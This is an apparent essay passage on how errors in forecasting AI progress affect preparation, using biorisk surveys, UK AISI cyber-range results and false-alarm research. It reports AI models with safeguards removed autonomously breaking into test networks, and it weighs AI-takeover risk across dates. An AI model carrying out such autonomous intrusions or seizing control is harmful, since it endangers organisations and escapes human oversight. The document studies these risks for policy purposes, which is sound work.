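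In practice, people may know less about *L* and *r* than about *p*. If preparation would avert 2% of the loss instead of 20%, the threshold rises from 5% to 50%. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.5%. Two officials could therefore agree on the forecast and still disagree widely about what to do. AI companies' safety policies don't usually provide figures for *L* or *r*. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most set capability limits above which a system needs extra safeguards, and use these limits as proxies for the likelihood and severity of harm without estimating either. Even the probability can remain uncertain once a system exists. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that current tests are not good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

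The formula also compares preparing now only with never preparing, although an official may be able to wait. Suppose that in the 8% example, AI has a 1% chance of arriving in the next year and a 7% chance of arriving later in the period. Preparing now has an expected net benefit of 0.6. If the official could wait a year, learn for certain whether AI was coming and still prepare just as well, the expected net benefit would be higher, at 7% of 19, or about 1.3, despite the risk of being unprepared in the first year. But this assumes a perfectly reliable warning that comes early enough to act on, and Yudkowsky's argument about fire alarms was that there would be no such warning for AI. The case for waiting also weakens as the time needed to prepare increases.

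Precaution can also support either choice. In Douglas's example, a false alarm about dioxin imposes costs on industry and a missed danger harms public health, so calling one side "cautious" doesn't settle which error to risk. Preparing for early AI could do harm as well as cost money, for instance if public warnings encouraged others to build AI sooner. If preparing does harm of *H* when AI doesn't arrive early, officials should prepare only when *prL* is greater than *C* + (1 − *p*)*H*. In the example with a 5% threshold, setting *H* at 1, equal to the cost of preparation, raises the threshold to about 9.5%, so the forecast of 8% would no longer justify preparing.

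## What each kind of error costs

To decide how cautious to be, officials need some idea of how much harm each kind of error does. A forecast that is too slow mainly leaves them less time to prepare. Suppose a safeguard takes five years to put in place and the dangerous capability arrives in 2030. If work begins in 2025, the safeguard is ready in time, but if work begins in 2029, the公 public goes without protection for four years, until 2034.

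Suppose a capability arrives in 2030 and the safeguard against it takes five years to put in place. An official who expected the capability in 2034 would start on the safeguard in 2029. One who expected it in 2060 might also start in 2029, if the danger had become obvious by then. The safeguard can be late by at most the time it takes minus the warning people get without any forecast, which here is five years minus one. A forecast that is thirty years too late therefore does no more damage than one that is four years too late. If the safeguard took only six months, a year's warning would be enough, and even a very late forecast would do no harm.

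An official who expected the capability in 2026 would have started work on the safeguard in 2021, finished it in 2026 and paid for four years of upkeep before anyone needed it. The engineers would also have designed it before ChatGPT existed, and might have had to redo much of it.

### The virology test

The best figures for the harm a delay might cause come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. It covered human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

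Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts also considered a world in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. They put the annual risk in that world at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Over four years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 4.9% without these safeguards and 1.6% with them. Introducing the safeguards in 2029 instead of 2025 would therefore add 3.3 percentage points of risk, or at least 3,300 expected deaths.

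A later experiment gives reason to doubt that AI had already raised the risk much. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. All had the internet, and a random group also had AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their safeguards removed. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result, as described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast for the group with AI was 27%. Superforecasters predicted 16% and virologists 40%.

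Specialists had therefore underestimated AI's score on a test about laboratory work and overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Anyone who had foreseen the test result and inferred a fivefold rise in danger would probably have overreacted, at least in 2025. The 77 forecasters apparently did not make that inference. Before they saw the novices' results, their median estimate for a major outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, although o3 had passed the virology test months earlier. They were a different group answering a slightly broader question, and some may not have heard about o3. Those who took part again after seeing the results lowered their median to 0.2%.

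A better forecast probably wouldn't have changed what AI companies did. OpenAI was able to raise its rating of its models' ability to help with such weapons during 2025 by testing them. A better forecast could have helped legislators more, because passing and enforcing a screening law takes years. But screening also stops people who don't need AI's help, so a government could have justified it without any view about AI's progress.

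The forecasters may have overcorrected. They now expect 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeats the experiment in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If AI's usefulness in the laboratory rises with its test scores, even if it lags behind them, those figures will be too low.

### A network that took five months to build

In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which forecast that advanced cyberattacks automated fully from start to finish were "unlikely to 2027". On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25–35%, so the forecast left plenty of room for error. The NCSC also warned that technical surprise was likely. But it stated, without giving a probability, that skilled attackers would need to stay involved.

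The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether AI can carry out such attacks on simulated company networks. Its small test network had weak defences, and a complete attack on it required 32 steps, which AISI thought would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 an Anthropic model became the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, so it built harder test networks.

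AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It had stronger security controls than the other ranges, and AISI had not planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help, while an older model failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost as $168 a run and quotes AISI's chief executive: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

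AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. These are good reasons not to treat the result as a successful attack on a real company. Even so, the NCSC's statement about skilled attackers now looks too confident.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models substantially exceeded both trends. In the five months it takes to build a network like Zero Energy, task length grows by a factor of about 1.5 on the older estimate and 2.1 on the newer one. A test designer who relied on the older estimate would make the test too easy, but the difference is too small to explain why Zero Energy never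 stopped the models. With a better forecast, AISI could have started earlier or built something harder.

The forecast probably mattered less to the companies that such attacks threaten. In April AISI recommended regular security updates, strong access controls and thorough logging, which security agencies recommend anyway. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attacks using AI had increased since September but that, according to the NCSC, "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses open to AI. Companies that had put off basic security for years, even as ordinary criminals attacked them, might well have ignored an accurate forecast about AI too.

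An urgent warning did coincide with some action. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defence within months. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates. Nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, so someone judging the warning that month could have called it a false alarm. Two months later the NCSC was reporting the rise. It is hard to say how much of the repair work resulted from the warning, because AI was also making the flaws easier to find.

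### Acting before the evidence is in

The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting before they have good evidence of a risk may lead them to adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but waiting for that evidence may leave them unprepared for a sudden advance.

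One solution is to agree in advance on what to do if tests reveal a danger. OpenAI used this approach with Astra before releasing it. The model did well enough on early tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, so it increased its testing of safeguards and security controls. OpenAI based this response on test results, so it didn't need to forecast when such a model would arrive.

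Waiting for a test result works if the safeguard can be put in place within the warning time. A company can strengthen the safeguards on its own model before release, but a country can't replace the old computers in its hospitals and power stations between a worrying test and the next model. Only forecasts can give enough warning for slow measures like these. A better forecast would ease the dilemma but not remove it, because governments would still disagree about which measures work.

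### When the alarm is false

If forecasters predict AI advances too early, people may stop listening to them. In laboratory experiments during the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock and then called it off. When he threatened them again, they showed weaker bodily signs of fear, which he called the false alarm effect.

Some evidence from tornadoes is consistent with the laboratory finding, although feeling fear in a laboratory is very different from deciding to take shelter. In 2009, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter published an analysis of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place. They estimated that a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. They controlled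 for other influences, such as the tornado's strength and population density, but places with many false alarms could differ in ways they didn't measure.

Other researchers have found that false alarms have little effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed people in the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether they evacuated. In surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found in 2019 that residents didn't know how often local tornado warnings were wrong. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would take shelter. People may not do what they say in a survey, so these findings don't cancel out the casualty figures.

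How a warning expresses uncertainty may matter more than how often it is wrong. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night, and gave them advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Lowering the false alarm rate made people only slightly more likely to follow the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing increased their trust in the advice and improved their decisions.

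Nobody has measured the effect of false alarms about AI. Tornado warnings recur often enough for people to learn how reliable they are, whereas predictions of AGI come from many people and can take years to be proved wrong. Critics may also blame a whole group for one person's date. In his Forethought essay on broad timelines, Toby Ord predicts that this will happen in 2027, because so many news outlets presented *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. He worries that if advanced AI doesn't arrive until 2035, people working on its dangers may have lost their influence by the time it matters.

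Even a moderate loss of trust can change a decision. In the earlier example, preparing cost 1 and would avert a loss of 20 if the danger came, so it was worthwhile if the probability of danger was above 5%. Suppose a false alarm makes people 20% less likely to respond next time, and the danger has a 50% chance of coming later. The false alarm then adds an average loss of 2, which raises the threshold to about 14%.

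### Abandoned projects, hurried laws and races

People who expect AI very soon may also give up work that takes years to produce results. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, because AGI seemed too close. He later met many people working on those threats who said the book had inspired them.

A book takes about five years to have its effect, and Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time. The risk of being too late therefore removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. Suppose a five-year project would do three times as much good as the best quick alternative, but none if AI arrives first. It is still the better choice unless the chance of AI within five years exceeds two-thirds. If quick work is worth twice as much now because so few people are doing it, the long project is better only if that chance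 is below one-third. Many people who expect AI soon put the probability between those two figures, so their decision depends heavily on how neglected they think the quick work is.

Forecasts that AI will arrive soon can also lead to bad laws. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Ord suggests that White House officials had fairly short timelines in mind, and that if AI takes until 2035, the restrictions may have given China 13 years and a strong motive to build its own chip industry. This is a guess about the future, but it shows how a law that would work if AI came soon could backfire if it came later.

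Forecasts of slow AI progress can also lead to hurried laws. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared and settled the final terms in a three-day negotiation in December 2023. Ord thinks governments that wait for certainty will have time only for "knee-jerk" measures.

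The most dangerous result of a forecast of fast progress could be a race against a rival who isn't close. In the late 1950s, American intelligence estimates allowed for hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States, which was already ahead, went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The mistaken forecast was only one cause, since the armed services and their supporters in Congress had their own reasons to want more missiles.

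A government that wrongly believed a rival was a year from AGI might skip safety tests to get there first. The rival might then speed up too, bringing dangerous AI closer for everyone. This kind of mistake could last longer than a mistake about Soviet missiles, because satellites could count launch sites but can't show how capable an unreleased AI system is.

### Where preparation does most good

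People who agree on the probabilities still disagree about which arrival date to prepare for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. The paper uses "leverage" to mean how much good a given effort would do if AI arrived on a particular date, regardless of how likely that date is.

The usual argument for concentrating on early dates is that few people are prepared for them and the risk of an AI takeover is greater. But preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to go well. Two researchers separately estimated how good that future would be, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible.

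| AI research fully automated by | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The main worry in 2027 is that a handful of people would seize power during a sudden burst of progress, while by 2045 it is that authoritarian governments would have more influence. On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29–54% more in 2035 than in 2027. Lowering the risk by 1 percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. For someone who thought 2035 twice as likely as 2027, the equivalent reduction in 2027 would be about 2.6 to 3.1 points.

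Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would reach the lower figure, and recommends that they focus on early dates. It recommends that funders focus on dates closer to 2035, because new organisations need time to absorb large sums. The effective altruism community, which works on AI's dangers among other causes, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should probably focus on dates more than ten years away. Their work matters only if humanity avoids an AI takeover, which seems more likely with more time to prepare.

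The numbers are very rough. The two researchers differ by a factor of three to five on every date, and they admit that on another day they might have ranked 2027 highest. Their more useful point is that a person can't choose a date just by asking when the danger is greatest.

Some readers of Ord's essay still thought that most people should plan for early arrival. One gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. This reader argued that a world like today's is easier to plan for, and that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at later dates tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

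Many people may choose between planning for early and late AI by how much value each plan keeps if its timing is wrong. Suppose each plan is worth 1 if AI arrives when expected. If work aimed at early arrival keeps 60% of its value when AI comes late, and work aimed at late arrival keeps 30% when AI comes early, planning for early arrival is better whenever its probability is above about 36%. If both kinds of work kept the same share, the threshold would be 50%. Forethought partly agrees that work aimed at early arrival keeps more of its value, because such research also trains people who can later work on other problems. But some work aimed at later dates, such as encouraging AI safety research in China, must begin long before it is useful.

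Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, while people who already specialise in AI's dangers may be doing too little work whose benefits would come later. Another reader disputed the second claim, saying that research on problems other than controlling AI almost never explains how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. Nobody has a full account of how the money or the work is divided, so outsiders can't check who is right.

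### Measures that hold up under either error

People who can't agree on a date can still compare measures by what happens when the date is wrong.

| Measure | If dangerous AI arrives early | If it arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Security updates, access controls and logging | Fewer weaknesses for AI to exploit | Protection against ordinary criminals |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Less risk of an engineered epidemic | Protection against people who don't need AI |
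| Building harder tests of AI systems | Earlier notice of danger | Some wasted staff time |
| Drafting emergency powers without bringing them into force | A faster response | A draft that needs updating |
| Founding a new field of research | Too late for most of the benefit | Possibly a very large benefit |
| Restricting chip exports | A rival held back when it matters | A rival with its own chip industry |
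| Skipping safety tests to win a race | A possible lead, with more danger | More danger for no reason |

Security and screening are useful on any timeline. Tests and draft laws are cheap, and a government can drop them if it no longer needs them. Both kinds of measure make sense to people whose forecasts differ by decades. Chip restrictions and races to build AI do a lot of damage if the date is wrong, so anyone proposing them should have to defend a forecast. A new field of research does little harm if AI comes early, apart from taking people away from more urgent work.

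Measures that are useful on any timeline aren't always cheap. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC on vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long". Organisations presumably tolerated them because repairs cost money now and the attacks they prevent may never come. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told every organisation that progress in AI had changed its risks. That warning may persuade some to pay for work that was already worth doing.

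Governments can also split an expensive measure into stages. Suppose the five-year safeguard needs two years of design, which take a tenth of the budget, and three years of construction. A government that is unsure whether the danger will arrive in 2030 could finish the design by 2027 and then stop. If the danger becomes obvious in 2029, the government can start construction then and finish in 2032, two years late instead of four. If the danger never comes, the government has wasted a tenth of the budget, plus whatever it spent on keeping the design up to date.

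### Do underestimates cost more?

The evidence supports the view that starting too late is a worse mistake than starting too early for safeguards that take longer to build than the warning time is likely to allow, cost little compared with the harm they would prevent, and do little damage if nobody needs them. DNA screening and replacing insecure computer systems are examples.

The evidence doesn't show that starting to prepare too late does more harm than starting too early for every decision. Most of the evidence about starting too late consists of estimates of disasters that haven't happened. The epidemic estimates come from people who had just misjudged how well AI would do on a virology test, and another group of specialists misjudged how much AI would help novices. Cyberattacks have increased, but better security would have prevented many of them, whatever anyone had predicted about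 AI.

Overestimating the pace of AI progress can also reduce the time available to prepare. In 2016, Hinton told people to stop training as radiologists. An American radiologist trains for about nine years after university, so if students had followed his advice, hospitals could not have made up the shortage until well after his five-year forecast had failed. For forecasts of AI's impact on a profession, expecting too much can easily do more harm than expecting too little.

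The harm from a race to build AI is the hardest to weigh. The weather research suggests that false alarms reduce trust only modestly, and less when forecasts state probabilities. But an unnecessary race to build dangerous AI could end in the same catastrophe that early preparation is meant to prevent. A warning that AGI may be close could therefore do good if it leads a government to improve its defences, but great harm if the government tries to build AGI first.
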